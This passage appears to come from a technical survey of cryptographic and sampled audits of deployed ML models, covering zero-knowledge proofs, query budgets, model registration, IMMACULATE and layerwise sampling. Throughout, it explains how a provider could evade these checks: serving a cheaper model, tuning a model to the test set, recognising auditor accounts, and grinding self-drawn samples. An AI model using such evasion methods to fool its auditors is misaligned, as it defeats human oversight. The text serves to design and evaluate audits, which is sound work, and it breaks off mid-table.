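The two censorship prices apparently exclude the proof of training. The counterfactual audit, which costs $8,456, has to prove training twice, so one training proof for this recommender costs about $4,200. A provider needs only one training proof per model, regardless of how many censorship audits follow. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the $13 million average cost of a financial audit of an S&P 500 company, but their recommender is far smaller than a commercial one.

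#### Who approves the function

If the result is a count of sampled items that rank above the suspicious one, the censorship audits disclose at most 9.2 and 13.9 bits by the counting bound. A yes-or-no copyright audit discloses one bit, but rightsholders can ask about as many images as the provider allows. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained another classifier on photographs of skin diseases, where the same similarity check could do harm by confirming that a particular patient's photograph was in the training data.

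F can be any computation, including one that prints the training data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues mention this case but say only that the provider may then refuse to take part. Someone has to approve each function, because a provider that decides alone can also refuse audits that would embarrass it, and the auditor can ask for the weights if the choice is left to it. Agreeing on a list of functions in advance, as Arc does, at least settles which ones are allowed before anyone knows which results would be embarrassing.

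A function's output can reveal more than its name suggests. A function called "accuracy" could return 0.9124 followed by twenty digits that encode weights. An approver may miss this in a long program, but can easily require the result to be a whole number from 0 to 10,000. The result can then disclose at most 13.3 bits, whatever the program does.

### Limiting the result, and what it costs

Publishing totals instead of individual answers makes a model harder to copy. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest way to prove a test score, which is to publish a proof for every test answer and let readers compute the score. But a competitor could train a copy on those answers. To avoid this, the provider can make one more proof that checks all the others and reveals only the score. This takes more computing and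 a new design for each type of output, and someone has to audit the code that calculates the score.

Publishing only the total also prevents readers from finding problems that nobody thought to test for. South and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where a good overall score can hide much worse accuracy for people who aren't white men. A reader could discover this years later from the individual answers, but would otherwise have to ask for another audit. An approved list should therefore include scores for each group from the start.

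Proving only that a score meets a threshold discloses even less. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes ezDPS, which proves that a committed model reaches a given minimum accuracy on public data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) considers thresholds for fairness as well. The auditor learns one bit and can't tell a model that barely passes from an excellent one. The provider has to limit how often auditors can change the threshold. Otherwise, they could ask whether the accuracy is above 50%, then above 75% or 25% depending on the answer, and keep halving the range until they found the exact score. For a test of 10,000 items, this would take at most 14 questions.

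A query budget limits the total number of bits released. With a budget of 100 bits, a provider could release seven accuracy scores over 10,000 items. Other numbers computed from the model also count toward the budget, such as the distance between logits that IMMACULATE, a sampled audit system, releases. Because auditors can share results, the budget has to cover all of them together, and one auditor's queries may use up the bits another needs.

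Query budgets are harder to enforce on ordinary customers, who can open new accounts. Carlini and colleagues point out that a provider would have to track all customers' queries together, which creates a privacy problem. Removing log-probabilities and logit adjustments from the interface is simpler, but some customers use these features to control what the model writes.

Rounding outputs gives less protection than it seems to. If the toy model rounded to the nearest hundred, −5, −2 and −3 would all become 0. But the input (100000, 0) would give 299,995, which rounds to 300,000, and dividing by 100,000 gives w1 = 3. Wu and colleagues describe a similar attack on small neural networks, which defeats rounding by comparing outputs for inputs that are farther apart. A provider that rounds therefore also has to restrict the range of inputs.

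Random noise has a similar weakness. In Khilar's artificial network, noise about as large as the logits damaged the recovered last layer but didn't hide the width. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changes to the logits meant to hide the width as well, while keeping the model usable.

A provider can't add noise to a result after proving it, because the proof would no longer match, so the noise has to be part of the proved computation. A provider that could choose the noise freely could turn a failing score into a passing one. To prevent this, it would have to commit to a secret key in advance and prove that it derived the noise from the key and the question. Anyone with the key could subtract the noise. Repeating a question would give the same noise, so an auditor couldn't average it away like that, although asking many slightly different questions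 might still work.

Adding noise makes the audit less accurate. Noise of up to 50 in either direction on a count of correct answers out of 10,000 would make it hard to detect the removal of one record, but a model with a true accuracy of 90.3% could fail a 90% threshold.

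## What an auditor may conclude from a valid proof

An auditor who accepts a proof of inference may conclude that the provider knows weights that match the commitment and give this output on this input under the public rules. For the toy model, this means that the provider knows three numbers and a salt that match C, and that the formula with these numbers turns (4, 1) into 9. The conclusion holds except with negligible probability, as long as the commitment is binding and, if the system uses setup values, nobody kept the secret number used to generate them.

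The auditor must also check that the constraints express the intended rules, which Lim and Yong treat as a separate question from soundness. If the toy model's last constraint accepted any y within 1 of the true sum, the provider could prove 8, 9 or 10, even with a perfectly sound proof system. Lim and Yong's own constraints accept a range of values for normalization, a step that rescales activations, and they have not shown that every value in the range leads to the same tokens.

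Auditors usually want to know whether the provider is running the model it advertises, whether that model is the one that passed an earlier audit, and whether it treats people fairly. A valid proof can be part of the evidence, but it doesn't establish any of these on its own.

### The advertised model

A commitment binds the provider to particular weights, "not a marketing name", as Lim and Yong put it. A provider that sells a model called Large could commit to the weights of its model Small and attach a valid proof about Small to every answer. To rule this out, the auditor needs a trusted record that links each model name to a commitment.

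*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes how such a registration could work for models with public weights. Before the first request, the publisher submits the architecture and the weights to a trusted registrar. The registrar checks that they have the declared structure and that the numbers stay within the declared bounds. It then fixes a commitment to each table of weights and publishes an identifier for the model.

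The record has to include the scale as well as the weights, because a committed whole number of 27 stands for 0.27 if the scale is 100 and 2.7 if the scale is 10. Lim and Yong would also register the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the normalization parameters, the rule for choosing tokens and the software version. Two tokenizers can turn the same prompt into different tokens, so a proof about tokens alone does not establish which text the model was given.

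The provider shouldn't keep the record itself. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* warns of a conflict of interest if an agency maintains the reference record for a model it uses, and says a regulator, an international standards body or a consortium would be preferable. The record should also be public. Otherwise, a provider could give different customers different commitments and produce valid proofs for each.

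If the weights are secret, the registrar can't recompute the commitment from published files. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that the provider post its commitment publicly and open it to a regulator, while users check their answers against the same commitment with zero-knowledge proofs. A provider that won't show its weights even to a regulator can still register, but the record then shows only that the provider attached this name to this commitment on a certain date. Auditors can detect a later switch to different weights, but they can't independently check which weights the provider registered as "Large".

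### The audited model

Suppose a vendor trains a model to be safe and unbiased at some cost in performance, publishes the good safety results, and then serves a version without that training. South and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. Their remedy is to connect the test results to later answers through a hash of the weights:

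1. The provider runs the model on the test set and makes a proof for each answer. Every proof includes the same hash of the secret weights.
2. It publishes the proofs, or a single proof of the overall score, as an evaluation certificate.
3. Later, a user who received the answer y\* to the input x\* can challenge the provider to prove it. The user checks the proof and compares its hash with the one in the certificate.

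If the hashes match, the proved answer came from the same weights that were used to get the score. An updated model needs a new certificate. The hash doesn't cover hidden instructions, so a provider that uses them, as in Song's design, must commit to them too. The auditor must then check that the tested model had the same instructions as the deployed one.

South and colleagues let the provider answer immediately and make the proof afterwards, because proving was slow in their system. Each proof for a language model with only 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes and covered a single token. Newer systems are far faster, but proving still takes longer than answering.

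A proof made afterwards shows that the committed model can produce the answer, but not that it did so at the time. Suppose the toy provider secretly serves a model that needs less compute, 2·x1 + x2. For (4, 1) this substitute also gives 9, so the provider can answer with it and later prove the 9 with the committed model. The customer who asked about (4, 1) has lost nothing, since the committed model would have given the same answer. But for (1, 0) the substitute gives 2 and the committed model gives −2, so the provider couldn't prove that answer if someone challenged it. Proving one challenged answer therefore gives little evidence about the answers that nobody challenged. South and colleagues argue that proofs of enough varied answers give reasonable assurance about the service as a whole, though how much assurance they give depends on how the auditor chooses which answers to check.

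### The arithmetic of the deployed model

Most companies serve their models in floating-point arithmetic, while most proofs cover a whole-number version of the model. Proving floating-point arithmetic directly requires extra constraints for exponents, normalization and rounding in every operation. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that proving the matrix products of a 14-billion-parameter model this way would take about 67 days and 73 to 139 times as much memory as proving them in whole numbers.

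Lim and Yong compared the floating-point and whole-number versions of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 334,705 positions from a standard collection of Wikipedia text. The whole-number version predicted the actual next token only slightly less often, at 49.2% of positions compared with 50.5% for the floating-point version. But the two versions chose the same next token at only 84.8% or 84.9% of positions, depending on which sample text had set the scales.

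Small differences add up over an answer. If two models agree on 85% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, they will produce the same eight tokens in a row about 27% of the time. Lim and Yong found identical eight-token answers for 31% of prompts in a small test of 16. So even an honest provider that serves the floating-point model would be unable to prove most of its longer answers with the whole-number model.

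A valid proof of inference doesn't show that the model is any good. An earlier whole-number version of TinyLlama produced nonsense, agreeing with the original model on 16% of tokens in a small test. It stored the running total that passes from layer to layer in only 12 bits. Storing the total in about 24 bits raised agreement to around 90% in the same test. The provider could have made valid proofs for either version.

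Solberg found that Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B loses more next-token accuracy than two 8-bit versions of the kind companies deploy. Two changes would improve its precision, but together they would multiply the proving time by 1.45 for a text of about 4,000 tokens and by 2.02 for one of about 16,000.

A provider could close the gap by serving the whole-number model itself. The auditor then knows exactly which arithmetic produced the answer, but customers get the less accurate model, possibly more slowly. Lim and Yong's whole-number run of Llama-2-70B took 13.5 hours for a context of at most eight tokens, and proving a sample of its steps took another 21 minutes.

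Song's alternative is to serve the floating-point model and prove that its rounding errors stayed within the published limits. An auditor who accepts such a proof may conclude that each checked step was close to the reference calculation, but not that it was equal. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, either might pass. Lim and Yong cite a more worrying result by Zamir, which shows that in some specially constructed networks, small deviations that pass the check in every layer can together steer the final result. An auditor who can't see the weights has no direct way to tell whether the provider's network is one of these.

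### Behaviour on new data

A certificate like the one South and colleagues describe shows how a model did on one test set. An auditor usually cares about the people who will use the model later. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* argues that many proposals for cryptographic audits treat these as the same thing. The auditor wants to know that the model's error rate on new cases from the same source is at most some threshold t. The provider proves that the error rate on a particular set S is at most t:

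(number of wrong answers on S) / (size of S) ≤ t

Soundness applies only to this second statement, because S is part of it.

The paper defines a game to make the difference precise. The provider receives a randomly drawn test set, then chooses its model and training data. It wins if the model passes on that set, lacks the property on fresh data from the same source, and serves a purpose of the provider's own, such as denying most insurance claims. Even a perfect proof system doesn't prevent the provider from winning, because the model really does pass on the test set.

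In experiments on standard datasets, a model could score over 99% on the audit set but under 30% on fresh samples. Other models showed almost no gap between men and women on the audit set but a nearly maximal gap elsewhere. Common statistical tests that compare the training data with the audit data didn't reliably detect the problem. A proof of correct training didn't help either, because the provider had trained the model correctly on data it chose itself.

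The paper examines nine published systems and finds six at least partly vulnerable, though the cryptography itself isn't broken in any of the nine. The finding is conditional for three of the six because their designers didn't specify when the provider sees the test data. They did suggest using public datasets, which a provider can study in advance. Kang and colleagues' accuracy test avoids this problem because the provider commits to its model before it receives the questions.

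The remedy turns that order into a general rule, with a test set that the auditor draws at random after the commitment. Because a random sample never matches the whole population exactly, the paper adds a margin δ. The model passes if its error rate on the n test items is at most t + δ, and the auditor may then conclude that its true error rate is at most t + 2δ. The probability of wrongly passing a model above that limit is at most

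2e^(−2nδ²)

and the same bound applies to wrongly failing a model whose true error rate is at most t. Both sample sizes in this table keep the probability below one in a thousand, for a threshold of 5%:

| Test items | Margin δ | The model passes with at most | The auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 points | 700 errors | true error rate at most 9% |
| 40,000 | 1 point | 2,400 errors | true error rate at most 7% |

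Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. Each audit needs new items, and the provider has to prove the model's answer to every one.

The conclusion covers only new cases from the same source as the test. An insurer's model tested on last year's claims could do much worse after a flood. An auditor also learns little from an average about rare failures, which are often what worries people when they ask whether a model is safe. If a model did something dangerous on one request in a million, a random test of 10,000 requests would miss it 99% of the time.

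### Fairness proved from the weights

A model's owner can prove some properties without a test set, because they follow from the weights. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a certificate that similar people would have received the same decision, whatever their race or sex.

Suppose the toy model approves a loan when its output is positive, x1 is the applicant's income, and x2 is a sensitive feature that is either 0 or 1. For the applicant (4, 1), the output is 9 and the loan is approved. If x2 were 0, the output would be 7 and the loan would still be approved. With x2 = 1, the decision changes when income falls to 1, which is 3 below the applicant's. With x2 = 0, it changes at 5/3, which is 7/3 below. The certificate gives the smaller distance, 7/3, so everyone whose income differs from this applicant's by less than 7/3 gets the same decision, regardless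 of x2.

An applicant with an income of 1.3 would get no such assurance. The output is 0.9 if the sensitive feature x2 is 1 and −1.1 if it is 0, so the decision depends on x2 alone.

For a small neural network of ReLU units, the calculation is similar but longer. The units divide the possible inputs into regions with flat sides, and the network is linear within each region. The provider starts from the region containing the customer's input and searches outwards for the nearest side where the decision changes. Yadav and colleagues prove a lower bound on the distance to that side, which takes less computation than proving the exact distance. The provider has to prove its calculations only for the regions it searched, and the result covers every input within the proven distance, including ones that no test set contains.

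On a dataset of German credit applications, each certificate took about 1.17 minutes to make and was 43.5 kilobytes. The method has been practical only for very small networks, with around 130 parameters in one example, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units. It also gives no assurance before deployment, since each certificate concerns one customer's input. The distance also reveals something about the weights, because an attacker who sees the distance of 7/3 learns how far away the decision boundary is, while one who sees only approvals and rejections has to search for it.

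A regulator is more likely to ask about whole groups. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights and some public statistics, such as census figures, to compute a limit on the difference between two groups' average results. If one group's average x1 is 4 and the other's is 3.5, and their average x2 is the same, the toy model's average outputs differ by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The provider can prove this without using any individual's record. For neural networks, *FairZK* bounds how much each layer can enlarge a difference that enters it. Zhang and colleagues proved such a limit for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

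The upper bound applies to any population that matches the statistics, so the provider can't prepare for a particular test set. However, a fair model can get a poor score if the bound is loose. Zhang and colleagues developed the bound for simple fully connected networks, not for language models.

### The amount of computation

A valid proof can show that an answer is correct without showing how much computation the provider did, so customers who pay more for a larger model can't use it to confirm that the provider did the larger model's work. Gong and colleagues show that an answer can be correct without that work. For example, a provider could save the answer 9 from an earlier customer and return it to the next one who asks about (4, 1). Lim and Yong make no claim about the amount of computation, even when a proof covers every step of a run, and they note that making the weights public wouldn't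 change what a proof of correctness measures.

### What an auditor misses by not seeing the weights

The weights 0, 0 and 9 also turn (4, 1) into 9. Anyone who saw these weights would notice that the model's output doesn't depend on its input, but an auditor who sees only a hiding commitment and a zero-knowledge proof can't. No improvement to the proof system would help, because if proofs looked different for unusual weights, they would reveal something about the weights and so wouldn't be zero-knowledge.

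Secrecy also makes it harder to check a provider's other claims. Lim and Yong suggest that auditors confirm a report on whole-number accuracy by repeating the measurements on public files. A secret model has no public files, so the auditor has to trust the report or ask for a proof of it.

The provider can instead prove an additional property of the same committed weights. To show that w1 isn't 0, for example, it can add the constraint

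w1·v = 1

where v is another secret number. If w1 were 0, no v would work. For w1 = 3 and arithmetic modulo 101, v is 34, since 3 × 34 = 102 leaves a remainder of 1. The auditor learns that the model has a nonzero first weight and nothing else about it.

A proof can also establish a larger statement, as ZKAudit's proofs of training do. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that the provider trained a decision tree under fairness constraints. These proofs depend on where the training data came from. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* points out that Confidential-PROFITT assumes the provider commits to its real data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which aims to certify that a model will do well on new data, also assumes an authenticated training set. A possible remedy is for each person to sign their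 own record, but nobody has yet shown how to do this efficiently in such a proof.

| Gap | What the provider could also prove | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The provider knew the test in advance | the score on items drawn after the commitment | other populations and rare failures |
| The model may treat groups differently | a limit computed from the weights and public statistics | other kinds of unfairness |
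| Nobody knows how the model was trained | the weights came from a stated procedure on committed data | whether the data is genuine, unless its sources signed it |
| The proved model is a whole-number version | its weights are correct roundings of the committed originals | how often the two versions give different answers |
| The model may need less computation than its size suggests | the weights lack certain suspicious patterns | how much computation the provider did |

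The auditor has to know which property to ask for, because each additional proof rules out only the problem it was designed for. Someone who can read the weights may notice a problem that nobody had thought of. Each result also counts toward any query budget.

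## How sampled audits work and what they detect

Proving an answer takes far more computing than producing it. With Solberg's Sable, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. A service with a million such requests a day would spend $64,000 daily on proofs that don't hide the weights. FlashProve does hide them, and Song cites a proving time per graphics processor 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment takes to process the prompt. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs calculate with numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The provider also has to account for every intermediate value, and these values take up far more memory than the model.

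An auditor can reduce the computation needed for proofs by asking the provider to prove only some of its work. The auditor can sample whole requests, in which case the provider proves only a few answers but proves each one completely. It can also sample steps within a request, in which case the provider proves only parts of the calculation behind an answer.

### Sampling requests

Suppose the provider answers a share α of requests dishonestly, and an audit of a dishonest answer catches it with probability d. An audit of a randomly chosen request then catches the provider with probability αd. If the audits are independent, the chance that all N of them miss is

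(1 − αd)^N

Setting this equal to η, the risk of missing everything that the auditor accepts, and taking logarithms gives

N = ln(η) / ln(1 − αd)

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the provider cheats on 10% of requests (α = 0.1), an audit recognizes only 1% of dishonest answers (d = 0.01), and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing the cheating (η = 0.05). The number of audits needed, N, is then about 3,000. The formula doesn't include the amount of traffic, so about 3,000 audits are enough whether the service handles a million requests a day or a billion.

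If the audit uses an exact proof, the provider can't prove a wrong answer at all, so d is 1 and the auditor needs far fewer requests. The table gives N for a 5% risk:

| Share of dishonest answers | Audits needed if d = 1 | Audits needed if d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about 30,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 300,000 |
| one in a million | about 3 million | about 300 million |

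In 2022, Kang and colleagues calculated the cost of such audits for a small image classifier, at about 17 cents per proof. To show with 95% confidence that a provider had tampered with at most 5% of its predictions, a customer needed 72 proofs, which cost $11.99. A limit of 1% required 366 proofs, which cost $60.96. (Their confidence interval splits the 5% risk between its two ends, so η is 0.025, and with d = 1 the formula gives 72 and 367.) A million predictions from Google's image service cost $1,500 at the time, so the larger audit would have added about 4% if proofs for Google's model had cost the same. In their protocol, a customer who contests answers pays for the proofs if they are valid and receives the provider's deposit if they aren't.

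The auditor has to guess α, and the choice matters a great deal. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, since cheating on fewer would save it little. *API-TAIL* (2026), which tests for swapped models from the text of the answers, however, treats low cheating rates as both the hard case and the economically relevant one, because they save the provider money while leaving most answers unchanged.

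A provider with other motives may need to give very few dishonest answers. If a service with a billion requests a day falsified one answer in a million, it would give a thousand false answers daily, and 3,000 exact proofs would have a 0.3% chance of including one. An auditor who suspects that a provider mistreats a particular group has to sample from that group's requests, because the share of dishonest answers would be much higher there.

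### IMMACULATE

IMMACULATE, the system by Guo and colleagues, audits a commercial language model by sampling requests:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to a full-precision version of its model.
2. For every request, the provider records the logits behind each choice of token, and sends the user a salted hash of them with the answer.
3. The auditor poses as an ordinary user. After receiving an answer, it reveals that it is an auditor and asks for a proof.
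4. The provider reruns the request on the full-precision model and proves how far the new logits are from the recorded ones.

The provider has to send the hash before it knows which answers the auditor will pick. Otherwise, it could serve a cheaper model to everyone and invent suitable logits only for the audited answers.

The rerun reuses the tokens of the original answer, because if it generated its own, a tiny rounding difference could change one token and, with it, the rest of the answer. At each step, the test compares the probabilities that the two sets of logits give to the possible tokens. One measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the served model gave three tokens 70%, 20% and 10%, and the full-precision model gives them 66%, 23% and 11%, the differences are 4, 3 and 1 percentage points and the distance is 0.04. The auditor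 flags an answer if too many of its steps have a distance above some threshold.

Guo and colleagues tested this on four open models. They treated 16-bit arithmetic as honest, and 8-bit arithmetic or a smaller model from the same family as cheating. The detection rate, meaning the share of dishonest answers that the test flagged, varies with the set of questions.

| Model | Steps with a distance above 0.1: honest | 8-bit | Smaller model | Detection rate: 8-bit | Smaller model |
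|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested | 2.0–5.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested | 3.0–10.3% | not tested |

If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests, N is about 2,300 at the lowest rate in the table (1.3%) and 70 at the lowest rate for a smaller model (42%).

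These numbers apply only if one flag is enough to convict the provider, but honest answers can occasionally trigger the test too. Guo and colleagues estimate that this happens less than once in 100,000 honest answers. They extrapolated that rate, because they tested only thousands of honest answers and none were flagged. At one false alarm in 100,000, an auditor who checked 3,000 answers a day would wrongly flag an honest provider about once a month. Guo and colleagues let a provider have up to three flags per 3,000 audits, which cuts the daily chance of rejecting an honest one to less than one in ten million.

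The allowance also protects dishonest providers. In the example with α = 0.1 and d = 0.01, the auditor expects three flags a day and has about a 35% chance of getting a fourth. Raising that chance to 95% would take a week of such audits, or 21,000 in all.

#### Cost and trust

Recording and hashing the logits reduced the service's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. The rerun takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. Guo and colleagues consider this negligible because fewer than one request in 100,000 would need it. With 3,000 audits a day, the share is that small only if the service handles more than 300 million requests a day. A service with one million daily requests would rerun 0.3% of them, and the reruns would take longer than all its ordinary inference combined.

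The prototype ran the full-precision model inside a secure enclave on an ordinary processor instead of making zero-knowledge proofs, so its auditor has to trust the chip maker. The 400- to 900-fold overhead is that of the enclave. The design could use a zero-knowledge proof instead, but Guo and colleagues haven't measured one. It would probably be much slower, because it would have to cover floating-point arithmetic.

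The provider's weights and logits stay hidden, but the auditor receives the distribution of distances for each audited answer. This distribution depends on the weights and shows how precisely the provider calculates. The provider could disclose only one bit per answer by proving just whether the answer exceeded the thresholds. But the auditor could then no longer combine the distances from many answers, which is the clearest way to tell honest providers from dishonest ones.

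IMMACULATE also works only if the provider can't recognize the auditor's requests before answering them. Since the auditor identifies itself after each answer, the provider learns which account it used and could treat that account honestly from then on. Auditors would need a steady supply of new accounts and realistic questions, or they could ask ordinary users to request proofs of their own answers.

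### Sampling steps inside a request

Lim and Yong's system, Sampled Layerwise Proofs, cuts the model into chunks, roughly two per layer, and works as follows:

1. The provider runs the model and commits to the values at every boundary between chunks. Neighbouring chunks share a commitment, so the output of one has to be the input of the next.
2. Once all the commitments are fixed, a random draw selects some of the chunks.
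3. The provider proves the selected chunks and the chunks at both ends, which connect the calculation to the prompt and the answer.
4. The auditor works out separately which chunks the draw selected, and rejects the audit if any proof is missing or invalid.

The toy model could have three chunks. The first turns (4, 1) into the products 12 and 2, the second adds them to get 14, and the third subtracts 5 to get 9. Suppose the provider wants to claim that the output is 10, so it commits to 15 in place of 14 and calculates honestly from there. The first and third chunks are correct, because 15 − 5 = 10. Only a proof of the second chunk would fail, and the provider has to produce that proof only if the draw selects that chunk.

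Let M be the number of chunks without the two ends, b the number of bad ones among them, and s the number that the draw selects. There are C(M, s) ways to choose s chunks out of M, and C(M − b, s) of them avoid every bad chunk. If all choices are equally likely, the chance of missing the fraud is

C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

Lim and Yong's run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 had 163 chunks, of which they proved five. Two were the ends, and a draw selected the other three from the remaining 161. If one of those 161 had been bad, the chance of missing it would have been

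C(160, 3) / C(161, 3) = 158/161

This leaves a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of covering it. Selecting 20 chunks would raise the chance to 12.4%. Reaching 95% in a single audit would require selecting 153 of the 161 chunks, and proving all of them would take the provider little more work.

Repeated audits help if the provider cheats repeatedly. If it falsifies one chunk in every request, 160 independent audits have a 95% chance of catching it. If it does so in only a tenth of its requests, the same chance requires about 1,600 audits, according to the formula for sampling requests with d = 3/161. At the speed of Lim and Yong's run, auditing 160 requests would take three months.

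Making each proof more secure wouldn't help, because the provider only has to prove the chunks that the draw selects. Lim and Yong also calculate that, to deter cheating at these odds, a fine would have to be more than 53.7 times what the provider gains from cheating on a request if every request is audited, and more than 537 times if only a tenth are.

#### Saving money or changing an answer

A provider that wants to save computing time has to fake many chunks. If it faked 80 of the 161, checking three at random would catch it 87.5% of the time. A provider that only wants a different answer might need to fake just one chunk, as in the toy example, though Lim and Yong haven't shown that every change to an answer is possible this way. If the provider alters only one boundary, the chunks on both sides of it are bad. To avoid the second bad chunk, it has to recalculate everything that follows,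 which takes no more computation than honest inference. Sampling is therefore better at catching providers that skip computation than ones that manipulate particular answers.

#### What sampling saves

Lim and Yong proved the same run of the small model TinyLlama at five levels of sampling. The last column gives the chance that the sample includes the bad chunk when there is only one and it is among the 45 not at the ends.

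| Chunks drawn | Chunks proved | Time | Proof size | Chance of covering one bad chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 47 | 62.5 s | 75.5 KiB | 0% |
| 2 | 4 of 47 | 159.1 s | 1.25 MiB | 4.4% |
| 5 | 7 of 47 | 276.8 s | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% |
| 10 | 12 of 47 | 324.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% |
| 45 | 47 of 47 | 1,256.1 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% |

Proving five randomly drawn chunks took 22% as long as a full proof and had an 11% chance of including the bad chunk. Relative to the chance of detection, the sampled proofs took longer than the full one, partly because the provider has to commit to every boundary and prove both ends however many chunks are drawn. Each row is a single run, and some chunks take longer to prove than others. Sampling saves time only if the auditor accepts a small chance of detection per request. An auditor who becomes suspicious can later ask for all the chunks under the same commitments,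 as long as the provider has kept the trace.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that avoids most of the computation by having the provider reveal values instead of proving them. The provider first commits to the trace. The auditor picks a random output value and checks it against the values and weights that produced it, then picks one of those values and repeats the check, continuing back to the input. In the toy model, the auditor might check that 12 + 2 − 5 = 9 and then that 3 × 4 = 12. This takes the provider milliseconds, but the auditor sees a weight each time.

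Checking isolated random values, the first method tried, didn't work well. When a provider used a different model, the discrepancies mostly appeared in the late layers, so a check in an early layer usually passed. In experiments, checks along a whole path caught every substitution by a very different model and several deliberate attempts to forge a trace. These results apply to particular attacks and don't give a bound like the formula above, which holds for any set of bad chunks.

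### When to draw the sample, and who draws it

A provider that knows which parts will be sampled before it commits can put the false values outside the sample. *NanoZK*, which also allows checking only some layers, therefore requires the sample to be chosen after the provider commits.

An auditor might prefer to check the layers that matter most. *NanoZK* ranks layers by how strongly their weights affect the output. In three small models, checking the top half of the ranking covered about ten percentage points more of the total effect than checking a random half. But the provider has the weights, so it can work out the same ranking and cheat in the unchecked half. *TensorCommitments* (2026) combines the two methods, choosing the most important layers with some probability and random ones otherwise. The provider knows the probabilities but can't predict which layers will be checked, because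 the auditor draws fresh random numbers after the provider has published its commitment.

#### Why the provider shouldn't make the draw

*NanoZK* suggests computing the sample by hashing the published commitments, the same Fiat-Shamir method that makes proofs non-interactive. Anyone can check the result, and the provider can't choose it directly. But the provider can keep trying until it gets a sample it likes, which cryptographers call grinding. It falsifies a boundary, commits, and computes the hash to see which chunks it would have to prove. If they include a bad one, it changes something small and commits again to get a new sample.

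Lim and Yong tested the attack on the small language model GPT-2, with two bad chunks among 25 and a sample of ten. An honestly drawn sample would catch this fraud 65% of the time. In 200 trials, the provider needed three attempts on average and 16 at worst to avoid detection. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, so the attack took about 40 milliseconds on average. The first attempt would nearly always succeed against the 70-billion-parameter model's sample of three.

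Fiat-Shamir is safe inside the proofs themselves because a false proof passes with a probability like 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and nobody can try that often. A sample can be made safe in the same way if it is large enough. Song assumes that a provider may make up to 2⁶⁴ attempts and takes 105 samples from each of three pools of steps, 315 in all. If half of the computation in a pool is bad, weighted by its cost, all 105 samples miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's chance of success is only about

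2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

With a random seed from outside, Song allows for 2³⁰ attempts and a larger risk of error, and 153 samples are enough.

Song's guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation in a pool is bad or at least half of the tokens break the sampling rule. A provider could replace 49% of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song argues this would be an awkward way to save money, since the provider would have to keep two models loaded. Lowering the limit from one half to one tenth requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

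#### Drawing from outside

With the small samples that Lim and Yong use, someone other than the provider must supply the randomness after the commitments are fixed. The auditor can send a fresh random number, or both sides can agree in advance on a particular announcement from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at set times. They need to agree in advance because a provider that could choose among past announcements would pick one that suited it.

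The provider must also be limited to one set of commitments per request. Otherwise, it could register a thousand sets before the draw is announced and then present the one for which the draw is most favourable. Lim and Yong want an independent service to record the set it accepts for each request, link any retry to the original request and note missed deadlines. A provider that sees an unfavourable draw can still refuse to answer or claim that its computer crashed, so the audit needs rules for those cases. Their software accepts random numbers from outside, but the recording service doesn't exist yet, and they measured their proving times without an outside draw.

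### Packed requests share one draw

When Lim and Yong pack twelve requests into one proof to save time, that proof has only one sample, which covers all twelve.

Suppose a provider falsifies one chunk in each request, and each sample contains two of the 45 chunks that aren't at the ends. With separate proofs and separate draws, the chance of catching at least one of the twelve frauds is

1 − (43/45)¹² ≈ 42%

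The packed proof covers twelve requests with a single draw. The provider can put all twelve frauds in the same chunk, which the draw has a 2/45 (4.4%) chance of finding. The packed proof takes 6.5 times less work than twelve separate proofs but is about ten times less likely to find fraud. Each packed proof counts as only one independent audit, so an auditor who needs 160 of them must cover 1,920 requests.

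## What stays confidential for sampled and unsampled items

The zero-knowledge guarantee covers only the requests or steps that the provider proves, and in a sampled audit most requests are never proved. Their inputs can still stay confidential, because a proof can't leak the input of a request it doesn't cover. The provider may also show a sampled item to the auditor in the clear instead of proving it, in which case the guarantee doesn't cover that item.

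Suppose the toy model has answered three requests, and the provider has published a salted hash of each request together with its answer:

| Request and answer | What the provider does | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
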